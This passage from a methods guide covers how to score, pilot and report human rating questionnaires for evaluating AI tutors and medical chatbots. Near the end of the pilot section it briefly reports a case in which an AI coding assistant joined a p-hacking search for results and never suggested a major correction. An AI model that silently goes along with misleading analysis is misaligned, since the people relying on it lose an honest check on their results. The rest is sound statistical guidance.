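The second problem with dropping pairs is that the remaining scenarios are mostly easy. This doesn't bias the result in the example, because A's lead is the same on easy and hard scenarios. But if A led by 0.1 on easy scenarios and 1.5 on hard ones, its true lead with equal weights would be 0.8, and the remaining pairs would show 0.38. Dropping pairs would understate A's lead because it would mostly remove hard scenarios, where B's outputs most often went unrated.

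Nagda and colleagues describe their exclusion rule in two ways. According to their methods section, they excluded cases with "N/A" on either side of a comparison, but according to the notes to their results tables, they excluded cases with "N/A" on any of the three sides. If each side had "N/A" in 20% of scenarios, independently, the first rule would keep 64 of 100 scenarios and the second only 51. The tables don't show how many remained for each item.

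When a paper doesn't report how many answers an item received, readers can sometimes estimate the number from the confidence interval. On whether the doctor acknowledged mistakes, the text version scored 90%, with a confidence interval from 81% to 98%. That interval is 17 points wide, which suggests about 50 yes-or-no answers. With 100 answers, it would be about 12 points wide.

*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) followed each simulated patient over three visits and applied the exclusion separately to each visit. This keeps more data, but the third comparison may cover different cases from the first. An apparent improvement between visits could partly come from that change, so claims of improvement should be checked on cases rated at every visit.

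### LearnLM's regression

A regression can use every rating, including those without a partner. For each item, *LearnLM* estimated a model of roughly this form:

rating = tutor's average + rater effect + scenario effect + error

Strict raters and hard scenarios have negative effects, while lenient raters and easy scenarios have positive ones. In the invented example, easy scenarios would have an effect of +1 and hard ones −1, and the tutors' averages would be 5.0 and 4.5. These numbers reproduce all four averages in the first table.

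The method was Bayesian, so it combined the ratings with weak starting assumptions, including that each average was probably near the middle of the scale. The rater and scenario effects were *random effects*, so the model pulls each one towards zero when there is little evidence for it. If the variance of ratings within scenarios is four times the variance between them, the model keeps *n*/(*n* + 4) of the apparent effect of a scenario with *n* ratings. With three ratings that is 43%, and much of the distortion from an uneven mix would remain. LearnLM probably had about 140 ratings per scenario, enough to keep 97%.

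The appendix on statistics describes this model in detail, but neither it nor *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* gives a rule for "not applicable" answers. The team most likely left these answers out, as statistical software usually does by default. In that case, the scenario effects would have corrected for one tutor having more ratings in easy scenarios.

The model cannot correct for differences within a scenario. If two students play the same scenario and only the one who is coping well reaches the point where the item applies, the model treats that conversation as typical of the scenario. The model also assumes that the difference between two tutors is the same in every scenario. An evaluator can relax this assumption by estimating separate scenario effects for each tutor, but the estimates will be less certain.

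The model as described also has no effect for the individual conversation, although about three experts read each one. If a tutor had an unusually bad conversation, all three ratings would be low for the same reason, but the model would treat them as three independent pieces of evidence. If 30% of the leftover variation belonged to the conversation, the variance of the average would be 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6 times what the model assumes, and the margins of error should be up to a quarter wider. Adding a conversation effect would fix this.

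### Measuring agreement in two steps

When an item has a "not applicable" option, raters can disagree about whether the item applies or about what rating the output deserves. A single agreement figure combines both kinds of disagreement. Here are invented answers from two raters for ten conversations.

| Conversation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
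| Rater 1 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 | N/A | N/A | N/A | N/A | N/A |
| Rater 2 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 | N/A | N/A | N/A | 1 | 2 |

*Krippendorff's alpha* is a common measure of agreement beyond chance. It is defined as

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

so it is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. It works with any number of raters and lets the evaluator choose how to measure disagreement.

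The first step uses only whether each rater considered the item applicable. The two raters disagree on two of the ten conversations, so the observed disagreement is 0.2. Of the 20 answers, 12 are ratings and eight are "not applicable". Two answers drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 12 × 8 / (20 × 19), or 0.505. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.505, or about 0.60.

The second step uses the five conversations that both raters rated, and measures disagreement as the squared difference between ratings. The average squared difference within a conversation is 0.6. The average across all pairs of the ten ratings is 5.0, so alpha is 1 − 0.6/5.0 = 0.88.

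These raters agree well about quality but less well about when the item applies. Rater 1 chose "not applicable" for both disputed conversations, while rater 2 rated both very low. We would expect this if the tutor had given the answer away and the instructions didn't cover that situation. The evaluator should clarify the instructions rather than train the raters to use the scale more consistently.

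Software that treats "not applicable" as missing would report only the 0.88. It would drop conversations 9 and 10, on which the raters disagreed most, because each has only one rating and so no pair to compare. Counting "not applicable" as 4 gives an alpha of 0.60 over all ten conversations, which wrongly suggests that the raters disagree about quality.

Alpha can be misleading when an item nearly always applies. If two raters agree that it applies to 96 of 100 conversations, and only one of them marks each of the other four "not applicable", they agree 96% of the time, but alpha is slightly below zero because they never agree on an exception. The evaluator should therefore report the percentage agreement as well. The LearnLM paper doesn't report agreement at either step.

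With three raters, the evaluator also needs a rule for conversations where only some of them rated the item. A simple rule is to count the item as applicable if at least two raters gave a number, and to use the average of those numbers as the score. Coverage then counts conversations instead of individual answers.

### Adding split items together

Splitting a compound item increases its weight in the average score. If "clear and constructive feedback" was one of five items, it made up a fifth of the average. Once it is split into two of six items, it makes up a third. To keep the original weight, the evaluator can average the two new items first and count the result as one item.

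Missing ratings can also distort a total. Suppose most tutors average 6 on clarity and 4 on helping students who are stuck. A typical conversation with both ratings averages 5, but an equally typical one in which nobody got stuck averages 6, because only the easier item was rated. Replacing the missing rating with the average of the others, as the DLQI-R does, still gives an average of 6.

The evaluator can solve this by first subtracting each item's usual average from its rating. A 6 on clarity becomes 0, and so does a 4 on helping stuck students, so both conversations score 0. The evaluator can then add 5, the mean of the two items' usual averages, to return to the original scale. This is a simple version of what the Rasch model does. It works only if the evaluator subtracts the same averages for every tutor, and those averages should preferably come from conversations where most items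 applied.

A total based on very few items is still unreliable, so the evaluator should set a minimum number of rated items in advance. The Swedish researchers excluded people who had usable answers to fewer than half of the items. Separate scores are better than a total for qualities that can't make up for each other, such as accuracy and kindness.

### Are the points really numbers?

Averaging ratings treats the steps between points as equal. But raters choose from ordered options, and the step from 6 to 7 may mean more to them than the step from 4 to 5. Suppose that tutor C always gets 5, while tutor D gets 7 half the time and 2 the other half. C has the higher average, 5 to 4.5. But if the step from 6 to 7 is three times as large as the others, a 7 is worth 9 and D has the higher average, 5.5 to 5.

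To check whether a ranking depends on how the scale's steps are spaced, the evaluator compares the share of each tutor's ratings at or above each point on the scale. If one tutor's share is at least as large at every point and larger at some, that tutor ranks higher however the steps are spaced. Tutors C and D fail this check because C has more ratings of 3 or higher and D has more of 6 or higher. When the check fails, the evaluator should show the full distributions and explain the difference in words.

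An *ordinal regression* avoids assuming equal steps. It supposes that each output has some underlying level of quality, η, and that raters move from one option to the next at thresholds θ₁ to θ₆. A common version is

P(rating ≤ *k*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₖ − η))

The model estimates the thresholds from the data, so their spacing can vary along the scale. Tutor, rater and scenario effects go into η, as in LearnLM's model. The model is most useful for single items with many ratings at one end of the scale, where a linear model can predict scores above 7. Its results are harder to explain, so it helps to convert them into the expected share of ratings at each point on the scale.

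Many medical studies use rank tests instead. Brodeur and colleagues, for example, compared management plans with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test is less sensitive to extreme values than a comparison of averages, but it still makes assumptions about the spacing between scale points. It ranks the differences between paired ratings by size, so it treats a difference between 5 and 7 as larger than one between 3 and 4. A sign test counts only how often each side was higher, so it avoids this assumption but uses less of the information in the ratings.

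Brodeur and colleagues first averaged many items on patients' general attitudes to AI into one score. Equal spacing between answer options matters less there because no single step affects the total much. A reasonable default is to use averages and a linear model for totals, and to check important results for single items with an ordinal model. If the two models disagree about which tutor is better, the difference depends too much on the choice of model to support a ranking.

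Finally, many papers convert averages to percentages. For a seven-point scale, the correct formula is 100(*x* − 1)/6, which turns 1 into 0%, 4 into 50% and 7 into 100%. Dividing by 7 is a common mistake that gives a tutor with the lowest possible score 14% instead of 0%. With the correct formula, the equally weighted scores of 5.0 and 4.5 become 66.7% and 58.3%. Differences and margins of error need only be multiplied by 100/6, so half a point becomes 8.3 percentage points.

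A five-point rating converted to a number from 0 to 1 shows a position on the scale, not a share of raters or conversations. Nagda and colleagues report these converted ratings in the same tables as yes-or-no answers, which also run from 0 to 1. AMIE's 0.82 for empathy corresponds to an average rating of about 4.3 out of 5, whereas its 0.87 for appropriate treatment means that 87% of the answers were favourable.

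LearnLM's two papers also use percentages differently. The 2024 paper reports an average preference of +31% over GPT-4o, on a scale where 0% appears to mean a tie. If 100% is the strongest preference, +31% is 0.93 points out of 3, just under "slightly better". In the 2025 paper, 0% is the worst possible rating and 50% is the midpoint. That paper gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for managing cognitive load as 82.1%, or +2.0 on a scale from −3 to +3. But +2.0 converts to 83.3%, and 82.1% converts to +1.9. Readers could have resolved this small discrepancy if the paper had included the original average and the formula.

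## Testing the questionnaire and reporting it

No scoring method can recover what a rater meant by an ambiguous answer, so evaluators should check the questionnaire for ambiguity before the main study. Checking the draft against a list of common faults takes the least effort. Interviewing a few raters takes more, and running a pilot and collecting repeat ratings takes the most.

### Reading the draft against a list of faults

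Survey researchers have long checklists for finding problems in questions. The Question Appraisal System (QAS-99) consists of 27 yes-or-no decisions about problems such as vague wording and overlapping answer options. Many of these decisions concern people's memories or private lives, which hardly matter when raters judge an AI output. A shorter list covers most of the faults in rating items.

1. Could an output satisfy one part of the item and fail another? If so, split the item or drop a part.
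2. Does the item assume an event that may not have happened? Add a filter question or reword it.
3. Can raters see the answer in what the interface shows them? If not, give the item to someone who can.
4. Could two raters disagree with the statement for opposite reasons? Use a scale that names both directions.
5. Can the writer describe an output that deserves each point? If not, rewrite the anchors or use fewer points.
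6. Will raters know what to choose if the system should have done something and didn't? Add a note under the scale.

Someone other than the writer should check the draft questions. *Survey question evaluation at scale* (Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues, 2026) compared several checks of 118 draft survey questions. Students who applied the QAS-99 to their own drafts flagged an average of 6.3 problems per question, while an experienced questionnaire designer flagged 12.1. The designer considered 30 of the questions double-barrelled, and the students had caught only eight of those.

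The designer may have been wrong about some of the other 22. When three experts checked the same 30 questions, their averages ranged from 7.3 to 11.3 problems per question, and any two of them agreed on about 72% of the decisions. It is therefore better to have two people read the items independently. If one careful reader considers an item compound and another doesn't, raters will probably interpret the item differently too.

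### How well language models find compound items

Roberts and colleagues also gave the checklist to GPT-4, which flagged only 3.5 problems per question. It marked two of the 118 questions as double-barrelled, and the expert agreed about one of them. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the prompt contained no examples of faulty questions. On the 30-question subset, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 6.1 problems per question, close to the students' 6.5. It was much better than GPT-4 at finding problems that bias answers, such as sensitive wording, but that doesn't show whether it was also better at finding compound questions.

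Another way to test a model is to give it questions with planted faults. *LLMs for survey pretesting* (2026) used 20 questions with deliberate problems and, for comparison, seven from the European Social Survey. The best set-up found 75% of the planted problems with few false alarms. Open-weight models found more problems but were much worse at telling flawed questions from good ones. This kind of test doesn't depend on one expert's opinion, although planted faults may be easier to spot than accidental ones.

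The request affects how many faults a model reports. In late 2023, Metheney and Yehle (2025), in *Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement*, gave two versions of ChatGPT 262 questions from existing surveys and asked for up to five features of each that could make people interpret it differently. GPT-4 called questions double-barrelled about six percentage points more often than GPT-3.5, which is an improvement only if the flags are correct. Asking for up to five problems may also encourage a model to find five in a sound question.

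Models can also answer a draft questionnaire as if they were participants. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) points out that most evaluations of such answers use questions that were already public when the models were trained. It proposes registering predictions before a survey is run. Tests of how well models find faults in survey questions have a similar weakness if the faulty questions come from well-known textbooks.

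Having a model review the questionnaire takes little effort and is worth doing, but a clean result is no reason to assume the questions are sound. Roberts and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Tao and others in which models did better when the prompt included examples of flawed and flawless questions. Combining several runs also reduced false alarms. The writer can then check each flag using the first question on the list above.

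### Watching a few raters work

In a think-aloud interview, a rater fills in the questionnaire for a real output while saying what they are thinking. The evaluator watches, mostly in silence, and asks a few questions afterwards, such as "What did you take 'guides' to mean?" and "What would have made this a 4?"

If a rater discusses only clarity before answering an item about clear and constructive feedback, the item needs to be split. A rater who says "I suppose it depends" may have found a missing condition. If a rater chooses the midpoint while saying "I have no idea", the "can't judge" option is missing or hard to see. When raters restate an item in simpler words, the writer can often use their version.

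Usability researchers often recruit about five people for this kind of test. If a problem affects a share *p* of raters, the chance that at least one of *n* raters reveals it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Five raters have an 83% chance of revealing a problem that affects 30% of raters, but only a 41% chance if it affects 10%. Two rounds of five are usually better than one round of ten, because the second round also tests the corrections made after the first.

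Interviewing people about a questionnaire's subject doesn't test its items. Before designing their message-by-message ratings, Jurenka and colleagues interviewed three people learning to program and six teachers and academics. The interviews helped establish what a tutor should do, such as not giving away solutions too early, but a teacher can care about that principle and still misread an item about it.

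Watching people use a questionnaire can also reveal faults unrelated to its wording. In *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues had 20 people evaluate answers from four language models, with five people using each of four rating methods. The definitions of the qualities appeared only when someone held the pointer over a small icon, and clicking the icon made the page jump to the top. Most participants had trouble finding the instructions or definitions, and some found the definitions only after an experimenter explained how. Someone looking only at the ratings could not tell which came from people who never saw a definition.

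The researchers then redesigned the interface for one of the methods. They put the definitions in fold-out text, kept the answer visible while people scrolled, and replaced the separate labels for each quality with one agreement scale. Five new people rated the same eight texts on ten qualities. They chose the midpoint in 33 of 400 ratings (about 8%), compared with 59 of 400 (about 15%) in the first group.

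This result is weak evidence for any particular change. The researchers made several changes at once, and because each person gave 80 ratings, one participant who liked the midpoint could account for the whole difference. It doesn't show that agreement scales are better than item-specific ones. Mertsiotaki and colleagues also report that agreement between raters rose from 0.965 to 0.975, but the paper gives both figures the same confidence interval, −0.18 to 0.26, which contains neither. The trouble with the icon is a firmer finding because the researchers observed it directly. Even after the redesign, two of the five participants struggled to find the definitions.

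### A pilot with planted differences

To test whether raters can separate accuracy from completeness, the evaluator can write four versions of each answer: accurate and complete, accurate but incomplete, inaccurate but complete, and neither accurate nor complete. Ordinary outputs are a poor test because an output that is good in one respect is often good in the other. With 12 questions and eight raters, each rater can see every question once and each kind of version three times. This gives 24 ratings of each kind, and no rater sees two versions of the same answer.

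The versions of an answer should differ only in the intended way. Cutting information also shortens the answer, so the writer should replace the missing text with harmless padding. Changing a correct step into a wrong one also removes the correct step, so it is safer to add a false detail and leave everything else unchanged.

Here are invented averages on a five-point scale. The last column shows what a compound item might produce.

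| Version of the answer | "How accurate?" | "How complete?" | "How accurate and complete?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Accurate but incomplete | 4.4 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Complete but inaccurate | 2.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Neither | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The separate items work fairly well. Removing information lowers the completeness rating by 2.2 points and the accuracy rating by only 0.2. Adding errors lowers the accuracy rating by 2.2 points but also lowers completeness by 0.6. That could be a halo effect, or raters may think that a false statement doesn't count towards completeness. The evaluator could probably find out which from two short interviews, and then add a rule to the instructions.

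If the planted errors had hardly lowered the accuracy ratings, it would most likely be because raters didn't notice them. Rewording the item wouldn't help. The evaluator would need to find raters who know the subject or give the raters a correct answer to compare with.

Evaluators can test the "not applicable" option in the same way. The pilot should include a conversation in which the student makes no mistake, one in which the tutor ignores a serious mistake, and one in which the tutor rightly ignores a trivial slip. Evaluators know the right answer in each case, so they can count how many raters choose it.

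### Reading the pilot's numbers

Suppose that in another pilot, five raters each rate the same 24 tutoring conversations on five-point scales. The table shows invented results for four items. It uses Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the raters agree, with one figure for whether the item applies and another for the ratings.

| Item | "Not applicable" | Midpoint | Agreement that it applies | Agreement on rating | Decision |
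|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How clear were the explanations? | 0% | 20% | – | 0.70 | Keep, and delete its near-twin |
| How suitable was the tutor's tone? | 0% | 71% | – | 0.05 | Rewrite |
| How well did the tutor respond to the student's frustration? | 75% | 4% | 0.85 | 0.68 | Keep, and add conversations |
| How effectively did the tutor guide the student to find mistakes? | 38% | 8% | 0.30 | 0.74 | Clarify when it applies |

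The draft asked both how clear the explanations were and how easy they were to follow. One rater's answers about clarity have a correlation of 0.68 with another rater's answers about ease. Random error lowers any correlation, so the two items can seem more different than they are. Dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two items' reliabilities corrects for this. If both reliabilities are 0.70, the corrected correlation is 0.68/0.70, or 0.97, so the items measure almost the same thing in these conversations and one of them can be dropped.

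Raters chose the midpoint too often on the tone item, and the evaluator should first check which raters did so. If one or two raters chose the midpoint on every item, the evaluator should talk to them. If all five chose it for this item, even for a tutor that was plainly sarcastic, the item is at fault. Asking how often the tutor was curt or sarcastic would give raters something definite to look for.

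The frustration item needs no rewriting. Raters agree on when it applies and how well the tutor did, but only a quarter of the conversations contain a frustrated student. At that rate, the evaluator would need 400 conversations to get 100 ratings on this item. Writing more scenarios in which the student becomes frustrated would take less work.

For the item about mistakes, raters agree about quality but not about when the item applies. The evaluator should read the conversations in which some raters chose "not applicable" and others didn't. If the tutor gave the answer away in most of them, a filter question and a rule about omissions should solve the problem.

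A pilot of 24 conversations finds only large faults. If raters mark an item "not applicable" in 6 of them (25%), the true share could easily be from 8% to 42%. A problem that never appears in the pilot could still affect about 12% of outputs.

It is also best to decide in advance which results will lead to a change in the questionnaire, and to hide which system produced each output. Otherwise evaluators may keep the items that favour their own system, and an AI assistant may not point out the problem. In *Geist in the Machine*, Magee (2026) used Claude Code to build and evaluate an AI tutor, with language models also acting as the student and the judge. Magee describes the first phase as an exhaustive search for results, or "p-hacking", during which the assistant never suggested a major correction.

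### Asking the same raters again

Low agreement between raters can mean that they understand an item differently or that they answer it carelessly. Having the same people rate about 20 of the outputs again a few weeks later, in a new order, helps to tell these apart. A simple model is

rating = shared judgement + personal interpretation + passing error

If shared judgement, stable personal interpretation and passing error are independent, the correlation between two raters is the fraction of the variation that comes from shared judgement. The correlation between one rater's first and second ratings also includes the fraction that comes from that rater's personal interpretation. If these correlations are 0.5 and 0.8, then 50% of the variation comes from shared judgement, 30% from personal interpretation and 20% from passing error.

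When personal interpretation causes the most disagreement, the evaluator should define the main term or add examples to the instructions. If the disagreement persists, experts may have different views of what good work is, and the solution is to use more experts. When passing error is larger, shorter transcripts or fewer items per session may help more. Raters who remember their first answers will seem more consistent than they are, so the estimate of passing error is probably too low.

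Alpha alone is also hard to interpret, because the same value can correspond to very different rates of disagreement. Suppose raters mark each of a tutor's messages "yes", "no" or "not applicable" for some quality, and alpha is 0.33. If 80% of the answers are "yes" and the rest are evenly divided, two answers drawn at random would differ 34% of the time, and an alpha of 0.33 means that raters disagree about 23% of the time. If all three answers are equally common, they disagree about 45% of the time.

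In both cases, a single rater's verdict on one message is unreliable. An average over thousands of messages can still show which of two tutors is better, as long as the errors don't favour one of them.

### Ten items for judging reliability

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire about how reliable an AI model's answers seem to the person using it. It covers five qualities, each with one favourable and one unfavourable statement rated on a five-point agreement scale. In the validation study, 193 people each tried two of five chatbots, asking some questions they could check and some trick questions, such as ones about people who don't exist. They filled in the questionnaire after each chatbot, supervised by 47 student experimenters.

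The ten items had a Cronbach's alpha of .87. After the unfavourable statements were reverse-scored, the two statements in each pair correlated at .65 to .79, so most participants must have noticed whether each statement was favourable or unfavourable. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the trick questions probably raised the alpha by producing more varied answers. They haven't yet collected repeat ratings or compared scores with the number of errors the chatbots made, but they say the scale should be renamed or restructured if scores correlate below 0.20 with factual precision.

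The evidence that people understood the items is weaker. The researchers asked the experimenters, not the participants, whether the items were understandable, and 87.2% said they were. But about a third of the experimenters had needed to explain the wording at least occasionally. Think-aloud interviews would have shown which words caused trouble.

A read-through would also have revealed several compound items. One was that the model often omitted or invented sources, and that it was hard to tell what was real. People agreed with this in 34.3% of the evaluations, but omitting sources and inventing them are different problems.

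The pair of statements about deceptiveness has a more serious fault. The favourable one is "False or fabricated information was easy to recognize", which assumes that there was some. The questionnaire has no "not applicable" option. Suppose a chatbot makes no errors at all. A participant strongly disagrees that it presented falsehoods confidently, which counts as −2, and chooses the midpoint for the other statement, which counts as 0. The formulas for a pair with favourable answer *p* and unfavourable answer *n* are

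score = (*p* − *n*)/4 and consistency = (*p* + *n*)/4

The score is therefore 0.5, although a perfect chatbot should get 1. The consistency figure is −0.5. Any figure beyond 0.25 in either direction is supposed to be a possible sign of uncertainty or misunderstanding, so the participant would look confused even though their answers were sensible.

Deceptiveness had the lowest average score of the five qualities, at 0.09, and the fewest consistent pairs of answers, at 61.0%. Müller and colleagues conclude that users find it hardest to judge whether a confident falsehood is recognisable. That may be true, especially since the trick questions were meant to produce falsehoods, but the item's wording could also have caused some of the inconsistency. A pilot that included an error-free conversation would have helped show how much.

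### The main study

Once the main study starts, the wording should stay fixed. The evaluator can mix in a few of the planted outputs to check that raters still notice the differences, and can look at the first day's answers by item and by rater. If a serious fault appears, restarting with corrected wording is better than combining answers to two different questions. Ratings collected before the change can go in an appendix.

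### What to publish

Readers need enough detail to judge each item. The table shows what a full record might contain for the recommended item on guiding students to find their mistakes. The numbers are invented and represent 1,000 conversations with one tutor.

| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Wording | The filter question, the rating question and every answer option, exactly as raters saw them |
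| Rule for omissions | The note under the scale, also word for word |
| Answers | 640 ratings; 310 with no mistakes; 30 "not applicable"; 20 "can't judge" |
| Reasons for "can't judge" | 12 didn't know the subject; 5 couldn't see it in the conversation; 3 found the question unclear |
| Scoring | Unrated conversations left out; average shown with 64% coverage |
| Agreement | 0.81 on whether the item applies; 0.66 on the rating |

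The report should give a separate set of counts for each system, along with the full distribution of ratings. It should also include the instructions, any training examples and a screenshot. Without the screenshot, readers of a published questionnaire couldn't tell that its definitions were hidden behind an icon.

Two existing templates cover parts of this. In *SPHERE*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose a short card that states what an evaluation covers, how it works, who takes part, how long it lasts and how the researchers checked its reliability and validity. They used it to review 39 systems. The card makes studies easier to compare, but it is too brief to replace the questionnaire. Their example, for a tool that helps journalists find story angles, mentions a survey with Likert ratings but doesn't include any of the statements.

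The Human Evaluation Datasheet, by Anastasia Shimorina and Anya Belz, is a much longer form for experiments on computer-generated language. Researchers fill in a separate part for each quality being rated, including its definition, the question raters saw and the possible answers. The form mainly records the experiment's design, so an evaluator would still need to add the counts of "not applicable" answers and the reasons for them.

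Published studies often leave out something a reader needs. The LearnLM team, for example, did not report how many answers were "not applicable". Mertsiotaki and colleagues list the qualities that people rated but leave the definitions to a separate paper. Müller and colleagues print all ten statements with the scoring formulas. Without these, readers could not work out that an error-free chatbot might get half marks for deceptiveness.
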